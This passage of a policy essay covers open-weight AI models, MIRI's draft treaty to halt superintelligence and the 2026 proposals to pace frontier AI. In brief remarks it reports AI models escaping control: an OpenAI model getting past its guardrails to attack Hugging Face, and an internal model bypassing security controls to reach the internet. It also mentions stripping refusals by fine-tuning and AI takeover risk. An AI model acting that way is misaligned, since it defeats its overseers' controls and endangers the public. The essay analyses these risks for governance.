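2. The models that people can download are strong enough to offset the ones that leading developers keep.
3. People who download the models have the means to run and alter them.
4. Developers keep releasing new ones.

Naam's appeal to history supports the first premise well, but neither of his two worlds is the present one, in which several closed laboratories compete. These laboratories limit one another's power to some extent without publishing weights, so the benefit of open release is only what it adds to that competition. His remark about thought experiments is also out of date, because in July 2026 an OpenAI model got past its guardrails and hacked Hugging Face, as Mowshowitz discusses.

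### Private models and scarce chips

Open models may lag by more than the roughly three months Raschka measured, a gap that looks small enough for them to act as a counterweight. He noted that laboratories may have stronger private models, and a company seeking dominance would not have to sell its best one. In the week after the letter, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington to preview a model it had not yet released.

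If a laboratory's private model is six months ahead of its public one, open weights are really nine months behind. Howard's reasoning then becomes an objection to relying on open weights, because the laboratory can spend those months using the private model to build its successor. Outsiders cannot measure how far ahead the private model is, which makes its lead the biggest unknown in the argument.

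Even compressed to half a byte per weight, K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just loading the model takes at least 18 of them. A hospital group could afford that, but very few households could.

A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of China's most advanced models changes little. The engineer argued that most people lack the computing power to deploy the models on a scale that would threaten China's security, and that the United States, the only country that has enough, already has stronger models. The engineer was defending open release as safe for China, but the same reasoning makes open release less useful as a check on the strongest powers.

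Hosting companies solve part of this problem. One observer quoted in Scientific American says open release unlocks "all that extra compute capacity that other people have invested in". A small firm can rent K3 from one host and move to another if the price goes up, so it does not depend on a single supplier even though it does not own the chips.

Training the next model is much harder. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. The four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, and their Chinese counterparts spent less than $40 billion. If even China's leading laboratories are short of chips, a start-up in Nairobi with a copy of K3 will not be able to train its successor.

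Howard thought people could get round this by pooling home computers over the internet, as volunteers have done for scientific projects. So far, the leading open-weight models have come from companies with access to large data centres.

Open weights could still weaken Nvidia, a very powerful company. Cheung and Wang explain that Chinese chipmakers can tune their products to a model once its weights are public. This reduces their dependence on CUDA, the Nvidia software most AI developers use. Huawei still needs four chips to match one of Nvidia's, which limits the effect for now, but Huang's campaign may end up helping his competitors.

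### A few suppliers, mostly Chinese

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and names versions of GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen. According to the Atlantic Council, the strongest Western open-weight model in July was Inkling, from the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab, and it trailed the leading Chinese models.

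Other governments have come to rely on such releases. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclosed their method, 17 started from scratch, 19 built on an existing open-weight model and 4 did both, so more than half depend at least partly on someone else's release. Singapore's national programme, for instance, built a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen.

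CFG, a European think tank, warns that uncritical use of Chinese open weights replaces one dependency with another. An article in Lawfare, an American law and security journal, compares these weights to the subsidised telephone equipment that Chinese companies once supplied to Ethiopia. Ethiopia needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to regain some control of a network it could no longer do without. Free weights likewise need chips, cloud services and software. Some in China see this dependence as an advantage. The legal scholar Zhang Huibin, whom Cheung and Wang quote, expects countries that adopt the models to "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it".

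These suppliers could stop releasing their weights. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has held back Qwen 3 Max. The day after K3's launch, President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to encourage open source, but in the same speech he called for laws and monitoring to keep the technology secure. CNAS, a think tank in Washington, points out that these aims will get harder to reconcile as Chinese models improve. Earlier that month, Reuters had reported that China's commerce ministry was talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about curbing foreign access to the most advanced models. The strictest option was to bar their public release.

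On 16 October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. In CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri described the proposal as a potential shift in China's longstanding support for open-weight models.

The draft is milder than his title suggests. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that technology already in the public domain would be exempt and that open-source exports would get simpler licences. The licences would be automatic, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), and DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered for open release by 22 October. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, during the public consultation. But a company that needs even an automatic licence needs the government's permission. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*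 (2026) concludes that Beijing is making clear that it can stop the outflow, though it isn't doing so.

If Beijing did so, everyone would keep K3.1 Pro, but users of open weights would fall a month further behind each month until another supplier released a better open model. After a year without one, they would be about 15 months behind the best public closed models instead of three. Amazon's Ergo makes that outcome less likely. It was about six months behind in December, so if Amazon stayed that close and kept releasing weights, losing all the Chinese suppliers would roughly double the gap. A few more suppliers outside China would therefore help a great deal, even if none of them matched Moonshot.

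### What cannot be taken away

Customers of closed models can lose access much faster. The risk-analysis company RANE (2026) reported that on 12 June the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The United States had applied such controls to chips before, but never to an AI model, according to another article in Lawfare.

Within days, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised "borderless access", and Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model, built on Qwen. The department later reversed its decision on Fable 5, but foreign customers had learned that a decision in Washington could cut them off from a model they relied on. Nobody could have cut off a company running GLM-5.2 on its own machines. This is the best evidence that open weights protect people from a dominant supplier or government.

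In November, the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives found that American start-ups and large companies were choosing Chinese models because they were cheap, effective and easy to customise. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

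Running Chinese models locally answers part of the security objection. A second Just Security article, which is critical of these models, acknowledges that companies can run them entirely on American hardware, so that no data flows to China and nobody in Beijing can manipulate the service. It considers this insufficient because the models are so complex. This worry is fair because no one can inspect 2.8 trillion weights and rule out a hidden behaviour. But a customer of a closed American model cannot inspect the weights and has to trust the maker completely.

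The chairs' warning that removal would take years also weakens the signatories' claim that open weights prevent lock-in. A company that has built its products around a model can change hosts quite easily, but it can't easily replace the model.

### Whether open release leads to more control

Mowshowitz disputes the balance-of-power argument, arguing that releasing a model openly could leave everyone less free than withholding it. In his view, if open models ever let private individuals threaten a state, the state will not tolerate it. Because it cannot recall the weights, it will control the people who might use them, at best through partial surveillance and at worst through dictatorship.

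Howard predicted almost the same surveillance from the opposite policy, because he thought governments could enforce limits on training only by monitoring everyone's computers. His prediction looks too pessimistic for now, because training a dangerous model still takes a large data centre, and a government can watch those and leave home computers alone. Mowshowitz's prediction becomes more likely as smaller models get more capable, because anyone could then run a dangerous one at home. It also assumes a disaster large enough to change politics, and the cyberattacks of autumn 2026 have not had that effect so far.

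### Using, altering and building

Open weights have very different effects on the power to use AI, to alter it and to build its next generation, but people on both sides speak of "access" or "power" as if it were one thing.

| Power | What it takes besides the weights | Who gains it from open release |
|---|---|---|
| To use a strong model | Chips, or money to rent them | Almost anyone who can pay a host |
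| To alter the model | Some skill, data and chips | Companies, universities, governments and criminals |
| To build the next generation | A large data centre, training data, expert staff and hundreds of millions of dollars | Very few who could not do so already |

Open weights spread the power to use AI widely and make that power hard to take away. Closed companies also sell to almost anyone, at least in normal times, so the advantages of open weights are lower prices and a more secure supply. The June export controls showed that secure supply matters.

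Open release spreads the power to alter a model more widely than closed release can, because customers of a closed model can make only the changes its owner allows. People have already made more than 100,000 variants of Qwen. The same freedom also lets attackers remove safeguards.

Open release does much less to spread the power to build the next generation of models. Developers can study a published model, train smaller ones on its outputs or use it as a base for their own. Many national projects use one as a base, but they still depend on someone else to produce it.

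Lasting dominance would come mostly from this last power, together with enough chips to run the result on a huge scale. Open weights therefore protect people well against a company that overcharges its customers or a government that cuts them off, but poorly against a company or state that keeps a much stronger model to itself.

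## A draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence

If the worst danger is that a company or state keeps a much stronger model to itself, one remedy is to stop anyone from building it. In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, published a draft treaty meant to do this, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It has fifteen articles with commentary and gives the numbers that the 2023 call for a six-month pause lacked. The researchers describe these numbers as best guesses and admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

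### Why the drafters want a halt

They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, and they think developers are not on track to align it before somebody builds it. A model's behaviour emerges from training, and nobody can set its goals by hand or reliably explain its choices. Developers have not even solved easier problems, such as preventing users from tricking models into giving forbidden answers and preventing models from cheating on their tasks. The harder problems will probably appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a mistake.

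Scher and colleagues conclude that a halt is the only acceptable course. Many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, and governments regulate nuclear plants to guard against far smaller risks. The drafters considered using early AI systems to automate alignment research during a short pause, but called this an irresponsible gamble because the systems might be too weak to solve the problem or too untrustworthy to work on it.

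Much of the treaty's severity depends on the claim that alignment will come too late, which the proposal doesn't fully defend. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in ten thousand will find the plan far out of proportion to the risk.

They estimate that if only the United States halted, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China halted too, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They therefore want the two countries to lead a coalition that eventually covers every country. The halt would last "potentially decades".

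### Limits on training

The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the European Union's AI Act applies extra scrutiny. Some existing open-weight models exceed the treaty's limit. The larger gpt-oss model took about 5 × 10^24 operations to train, so OpenAI could not legally have trained it under the treaty.

To train a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 floating-point operations, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance, get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and use only techniques on an approved list. Training below 10^22 would need no permission. A separate limit of 10^23 would apply to further training of finished models, including those that existed before the treaty. The authorities could make exceptions for self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests.

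The approved list would work against open diversification. Teams could still choose different data, but every team above the lower threshold would have to choose its methods from the same list. A new design, which might fail differently from existing ones, would need approval first and could count as forbidden research.

### Finding and monitoring the chips

Each country would have 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips and move it into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect hardly any hobbyists. A cluster of that size would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, and large data centres could stay where they were.

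The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic even by its drafters' own estimates. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues expect governments to find clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day and those of more than 1,000 within ten days, but they allow two years for the smallest. They also think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared facility, and members would normally refuse to sell chips to countries outside the treaty.

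The inspectors would have to check that nobody was using the chips for forbidden training. They could install cameras, measure power use or rerun a sample of the declared work. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. Training needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so slower ones would let the chips run models but not train them. If no method gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

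### Restrictions on research

A limit on computing power achieves little if researchers keep finding ways to build more capable AI with less of it. The treaty would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or reduces the computing power needed to train it, along with work on better AI chips and on training spread over many small sites. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

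To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track their job changes and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The drafters estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. That is few enough people to monitor, although about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences and millions have some technical knowledge of the field.

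The drafters' precedents include American law on nuclear secrets, which restricts certain information from the moment anyone creates it, and export rules that held back private work on cryptography until 1996. AI research is harder to contain than early nuclear research was, because so much of it is already public.

### Inspections, sanctions and force

An Executive Council, made up at first of only the United States and China, would run the treaty, with a technical body beneath it. If the Council suspected a hidden site, the country concerned would have 24 hours to admit inspectors, and each country could face up to 20 such inspections a year. Members would also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

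A country accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The Council could then demand closer monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage a project electronically, seize its chips or bomb its data centre, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. Members could also take these steps against countries that had never signed. A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to surrender its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, and the others could still attack if it then tried to build superintelligence.

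These rules would be weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The Council acts only by consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory, and neither would be likely to vote for a finding against itself. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each use its own intelligence services to watch the other. The treaty would constrain them only if each feared what the other would do after catching it cheating, and military action between them could start a nuclear war.

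### What would happen to open models

The treaty conflicts most sharply with open access over methods. Members could not publish, teach, fund or host prohibited research, so a professor who put a much more efficient training method online would be breaking the law. Eiras and colleagues want more people to work on alignment in the open, and LAION wanted everyone to be able to study how advanced models are made, but the treaty would make much of that knowledge secret.

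No article bans the release of weights as such, so a developer that trained a model within the limits could apparently publish it. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using models already in circulation. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above the 10^24 limit, many of them open. The treaty would prevent only large modifications to these models, which is the purpose of the 10^23 limit on further training.

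That limit would not protect safeguards. In their longest attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a model of 6.9 billion weights on about 300 million tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, this took roughly 1.2 × 10^19 operations, about 1/800 of the level at which monitoring begins. Someone could therefore strip the refusals from a downloaded model legally and unnoticed.

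The cluster limit would restrict use slightly. It covers memory as well as speed, and 16 H100s hold 1,280 gigabytes. Kimi K3 takes up 1,400 gigabytes, so it would be slightly too large for an unmonitored cluster. Slightly heavier compression would get it under the limit, and many smaller models already fit.

The drafters could tolerate this because they thought the models of 2025 were not dangerous enough to need control over their use. One of them, Barnett (2026), argues in *The Closing Window* that governments would have to monitor the use of any model that could cause a catastrophe or substantially speed up the development of one that could. A developer that deleted such a model could not prove that no copies remained. He considers the loss of control almost impossible to reverse if the weights became public.

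If open-weight models stayed about three months behind, governments would have only about that long to act after the first dangerous model went on sale.

### Why a pause needs few capable builders

Delay makes a pause harder even if nobody releases weights, because the cost of training is falling, as Pilz and colleagues describe, and more and more people can afford to train models with dangerous abilities. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of that.

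Suppose training a model with a dangerous ability costs $1 billion today and the cost falls tenfold each year. A company with $10 million could afford it after two years, and a hobbyist with $10,000 after five.

A pause is easiest to enforce at the beginning of this sequence, when governments need the cooperation of a few companies with huge data centres. By the end, they would have to monitor computers in people's homes. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model takes governments straight to that last stage.

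The treaty limits research on better chips and better algorithms, the two causes of the falling cost of training a model with a dangerous ability. If only the treaty's limits on training worked, that cost would keep falling until people could train such a model on ordinary hardware. The research limits, if they worked, would make the cost fall much more slowly.

### How a fixed threshold loses force

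How fast this happens is very uncertain. The treaty's drafters assumed that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two- to sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds a median of about tenfold by comparing models directly, but calls the method unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published soon after the treaty, estimates about twentyfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between two- and fiftyfold.

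Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would need, but suppose it is 10^27 operations with today's methods, a thousand times the treaty's limit. If better methods cut the requirement tenfold each year, it falls to 10^24 after three years. A developer could then train the system without exceeding the limit, although inspectors would still have to approve the run. After five years the requirement is 10^22, and anyone with 16 H100s could train the system in about a week without asking permission.

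| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until the system fits under the ban (10^24) | Years until it needs no approval (10^22) |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10.0 | 16.6 |
| 3-fold | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| 10-fold | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 20-fold | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| 50-fold | 1.8 | 2.9 |

The threshold would not hold for decades at any of these rates. Yearly improvement would have to slow to about 1.4-fold to keep the system above the banned threshold for 20 years. The limits on research are therefore essential to the treaty, though they are also the hardest part to verify.

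The authorities could lower the thresholds as methods improved, and the draft lets the head of the technical body lower them immediately for 30 days. But the permitted size of unmonitored clusters would have to shrink too. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to fewer than two after two years and less than one after three. The drafters acknowledge this problem and say it is unclear whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and that it would be wrong to try.

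Algorithmic progress would plausibly slow under a halt. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 came from two innovations that help more as training runs get larger. If so, a cap on run size would also hold back much of the measured improvement in algorithms. Epoch AI finds this plausible but notes that the study extrapolates from very small experiments. Some recent gains also come from distillation, which cannot produce a model more capable than the best existing one.

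Even so, a treaty signed now with the original numbers would be weaker than its drafters intended. If the tenfold guess is right, 10^24 operations now achieve roughly what 10^25 did when they published the draft.

### Whether the enforcers could become tyrants

A body that can inspect every data centre, question researchers and authorise air strikes could abuse its power. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because whoever first built an obedient superintelligence might gain unrivalled power, and between one and ten people might control it. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research, and that giving the body narrow powers and sharing control of it would limit abuse.

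Shared control protects against either superpower using the treaty alone, but it protects other countries much less. The two founding members could amend the treaty by agreement between themselves, while other countries could only make recommendations. A country like Switzerland, which built Apertus to reduce its dependence on a few foreign companies, would depend on those two governments instead.

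The drafters' comparison of a halt with the present course is also less clear than they suggest. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) had rated the risk of lasting authoritarian rule or similar lock-in as "Mid" under both a halt and continued light regulation. They rated it "High" only under an American government race for dominance. A halt therefore looks safer in this respect only if the present course is likely to turn into such a race.

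The danger would also grow over time. If dangerous training eventually needed only one or two chips, a government would have to choose between letting the halt fail and searching people's computers. Critics who expect a long halt to end in a police state are mostly thinking of that stage, which the research limits are meant to prevent.

### Secret projects

A violator could break the training ban with relatively little hardware. The drafters estimate that 100 H100 chips could perform 10^24 operations in about four months, and they expect smaller clusters to be quite difficult to find.

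However, a country that broke the ban would still be far from building superintelligence. If a dangerous system needed 10^27 operations, 1,000 hidden H100s would take about 32 years and 10,000 would take just over three. A site with 100,000 could finish in four months, but it would use as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can detect the power lines and waste heat. A secret project using present methods would therefore be either slow or easy to detect, but this protection disappears as the methods improve.

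Military sites are the most likely places to hide a secret AI project. Barnett expects governments to resist inspections there, but notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks on their nuclear forces despite deep distrust. However, AI becomes easier to build each year, unlike the missiles and warheads that nuclear inspectors were looking for. The drafters concede that leaders might one day have to choose between the risk that someone else is secretly building superintelligence and the risk of abandoning the treaty to build it themselves.

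### What the world would lose by waiting

A halt would leave people with the AI they already have, and specialised medical and scientific systems could still improve. But it would delay any benefits that more general systems might have brought, and some people would die of diseases those systems could have helped to cure. Scher and colleagues accept these losses.

Delay could also leave humanity exposed to other catastrophes. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) distinguishes "state risks", such as asteroids or nuclear war, which build up for as long as people remain vulnerable, from "step risks", which come with a single event, such as the creation of superintelligence. McAleese expects that a superintelligence, if its creation went well, would remove most of the other dangers, so each year of delay prolongs humanity's exposure to them.

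He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. On these figures, waiting is worthwhile as long as a year's delay adds less than one point of risk from everything else. Natural disasters add only about 0.0001 points a year, so the main risks that could outweigh the benefit of waiting are engineered pandemics and other new technologies.

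Suppose those other dangers add 0.2 percentage points of risk a year. If alignment research lowered the risk from AI from 50 to 20 per cent during a 30-year halt, the total risk, including the 30 years of waiting, would be about 25 per cent. If it lowered the risk from AI by only 0.1 points a year, the total would be about 50 per cent, the same as without a halt.

The result depends mostly on how well alignment research would go during a halt. McAleese himself expects this research to become more relevant as the systems it studies get closer to superintelligence, which suggests a reason for doubt. Under the treaty, researchers would have decades but would spend most of them studying old models.

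### A halt that never ends

Temporary bans sometimes become permanent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended operations at some of its nuclear plants for three months, and the suspension became part of a complete phase-out. A halt to nuclear tests began in 1958 and, after an interruption, led to the 1963 treaty that still forbids tests above ground. But the biologists who stopped work on recombinant DNA in 1974 resumed within about a year.

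The draft treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting it:

- Alignment researchers have built up a record of solving problems over several years.
- Experts agree that their methods work on superintelligence.
- Strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.
- A cautious, internationally monitored project is ready to do the development.

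Governments might also want answers to unemployment and the concentration of power. The drafters think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

These conditions appear in the commentary, not the articles. Under the articles, the Council would review the treaty every three years and could relax it only by consensus, so either superpower could keep the halt in place indefinitely. The conditions are also hard to meet. A system cleverer than its examiners might hide its intentions, and no test could rule that out. They require expert agreement, a lower standard than proof, but experts who have never seen a superintelligence may take a very long time to agree about one.

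A long halt could also become harder to end safely, because the hardware overhang would grow unless the Council used its power to limit yearly chip production. That difficulty would give governments another reason to extend the halt.

Writing the conditions into the treaty would help, as would a rule that the limits lapse unless members vote to renew them. But a renewal vote could let a single impatient superpower end the halt before anyone had solved the problem. The drafters fear a premature restart far more than a permanent halt, so their choice is consistent with their aims.

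### Openness that the treaty could allow

The treaty requires countries to share a good deal of information about AI, which is different from sharing the means to build it. Its technical body would test newly trained models and could give members a summary of the results. The body could also publish details if its head thought this necessary to reduce the chance of extinction. As early steps, Scher and colleagues want countries to share the locations of large data centres and fund safety research together. They also propose that the United States and China work out common standards for open-weight models and for testing whether AI helps people make biological weapons.

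Most of this openness is between governments. Inspectors would have to protect commercial and military secrets, and the public would see little of what they found. Outside researchers could still examine models already in circulation, as Arditi and colleagues did. The draft would not stop them from publishing such work unless it also showed how to make models more capable.

Safety research often does show this. Human feedback, for instance, is both a safety method and a standard way to make a model more useful. The treaty's research division would have to decide which results people could publish, and if it was too cautious, it would slow the alignment research that the halt is supposed to make time for. One solution would be to give vetted researchers in member countries structured access to results the division was unsure about publishing.

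## The 2026 proposals to slow the most advanced development

MIRI's treaty would need the United States and China to agree on a halt that might last decades. In 2026, AI companies and American politicians discussed much smaller steps, such as delays of a few weeks or months, limits on how developers use their chips, and outside audits. These would be easier to adopt, but it is less clear that they would slow development enough to matter.

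### A request for the means to slow down

In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They reasoned that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. The world might then want more time, but no company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together.

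The request was modest enough that people who disagree about what should happen next signed it. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, the start-up behind the open-weight model Inkling. In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI called the situation "a deadly race" and said people must coordinate to slow it down. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that a badly designed scheme could make things worse.

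The statement does not mention open weights, although any tool for pacing development would have to deal with them.

### Amodei's plan

According to Mok's *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (2026), the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of racing to build self-improving superintelligence. Within days, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities.

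His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His second was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet's machinery and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

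His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

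Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. A week later he seemed to soften. Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that he would support a pause if it were verifiable, global and included China, and that he warned against delays by the United States alone. The two positions are compatible if he doubts that anyone can meet the condition.

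Anthropic took some steps alone. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company had delayed the main stage of training for its next model until at least January. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve later models. In September, OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed security controls and accessed the internet without permission.

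### How much time a wait would buy

Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, which he compares to a control rod that slows the reaction in a nuclear plant. During the wait, a company could still sell the new model and train others, but could not use the new model in its own research.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model during the wait, and that model is only slightly worse.

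In September Amodei had hoped for "an extra year or two" to work on alignment. If each day of waiting produces about two days of delay, gaining even one extra year would require waiting roughly six months. The simulation depends on very uncertain assumptions about how fast AI will improve itself, but the reason the effect is small doesn't depend on those assumptions.

### The charge of regulatory capture

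In October 2025, before any of these proposals, David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it was using fear of AI to obtain rules that would burden its rivals. It is an obvious suspicion to have about a plan from one of the leading companies.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made a related complaint, although he wants regulation. He agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but he objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

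Anthropic's unilateral delays are evidence against the charge that its plan is self-serving, since competitors could use that time, but the plan for coordination supports the charge. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every leading company slows by the same amount, Anthropic stays near the top. A self-serving plan can still reduce the risk, but Anthropic's interest in the outcome is a good reason to let somebody else set the limits and choose the evaluators.

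### Four ways to slow American companies

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, published more detailed designs in August. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests four measures, each harder to run than the one before but better at reducing risk.

The simplest proposal is a temporary halt to all improvement of the most capable models, including private ones. A government could enforce it by making companies spend all their computing power on serving customers. Lifland and colleagues see this as a stopgap.

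The next proposal would let training resume within limits. A company might have to spend 70 per cent of its computing power on outside customers and 25 per cent on safety research, leaving 5 per cent for making models more capable. Since auditors can't easily tell safety research from other research, the company would have to publish its safety code and results, with a few exceptions. Any advance it disguised as safety research would then help its competitors as much as itself.

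Alternatively, companies could be allowed to use an AI model in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This is a much stricter version of Amodei's wait. The public would usually have had a model for some time before the company's own research benefited from it, which would remove much of the hidden advantage that private models give.

The last design limits risk itself. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a ceiling, such as 1 per cent a month. That is very high for a safety standard. Three companies at that level would together carry a risk of about 42 per cent over a year and a half. Lifland and colleagues chose the figure because, in their example, racing at full speed carries a 75 per cent risk of an AI takeover. A ceiling for each company also protects less as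 the number of companies grows, since ten companies at the same level would reach 84 per cent over the same period.

They admit that companies would pressure the assessors and that a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. Rules about computing power are cruder but harder to abuse in this way.

### Domestic slowing and Plan A

The same group had already published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal to slow AI development internationally. The two proposals differ mainly in how long the slowdown could last.

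| | Slowing in the United States alone | *AI 2040: Plan A* |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to agree | The US government, with Congress for some parts | At least the United States and China |
| Time it could buy | About a year at most, if China does not join | Years, possibly decades |
| What companies publish | Safety research | All AI research |
| How to guarantee compliance | Auditors inside the companies | Closer inspection, and chips altered so that they can only run models |
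| Main danger when it ends | China has caught up | Unused computing power allows a sudden jump |

Plan A proposes to counter that last danger with "mutually assured compute destruction", named after the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other.

Plan A takes almost the opposite approach to openness from MIRI's treaty, which would forbid publishing better training methods. Lifland and colleagues think publishing all research would make cheating easier to detect, bring more people into safety work and give companies less reason to pursue advances they would have to share. They recommend this only if everyone else has agreed to slow down, because if the United States did it alone, Chinese companies would get the research without giving up anything in return.

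### Whether slowing American companies slows Chinese ones

The usual objection to slowing American development is that China would win. Lifland and colleagues reply that Chinese companies depend on American ones, because they distil American models and use algorithms that American researchers discovered. Weaker American models would give them less to copy or steal. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the American lead is four to eight months and that China would need about a year to close it if the United States halted.

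By these figures, Chinese companies on their own would move at between a third and two-thirds of the present American pace. The blogger Scott Alexander describes an even greater dependence in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, where he writes that smuggled chips and stolen advances could keep China only one or two years behind, instead of four or five.

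The best open-weight models lag by only a short time, which gives some reason to doubt this. So does Kimi K3's time at the top of a coding leaderboard, which a company can't reach by imitation alone. If the gap is really three months, and Chinese companies slow down as much as Lifland and colleagues expect, they would catch up after about four and a half to nine months of an American halt.

However, a narrow gap doesn't refute the claim, because heavy copying would also produce one. It is hard to tell a fast independent developer from a fast copyist while the leader is still advancing. Distillation would also keep helping Chinese companies for a while after a halt, since the last American models would still be on sale. The lack of a better model to learn from would begin to slow them only as they approached the American level. The claim is therefore more convincing about why China would struggle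 to pull ahead than about why it would struggle to catch up.

Lifland and colleagues also argue that American companies cannot yet protect their model weights from a determined state. If the companies race to build a superhuman system, Chinese spies might steal it soon afterwards. Time spent on security could therefore leave the United States with a larger lead where it matters most. This argument holds even if Chinese companies are more independent than Lifland and colleagues think.

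### Hardware overhang

A short pause could also make the world less safe after it ends. *AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose, 2023) gave the best-known version of this argument. Nora Belrose, then at the open-source AI group EleutherAI, noted that most proposals would stop large training runs but not the development of better chips. From 2006 to 2021, the computing power a given sum could buy doubled every 2.5 years, a rate that would multiply it by 16 in ten years. If the pause then ended all at once, developers could use the whole improvement immediately.

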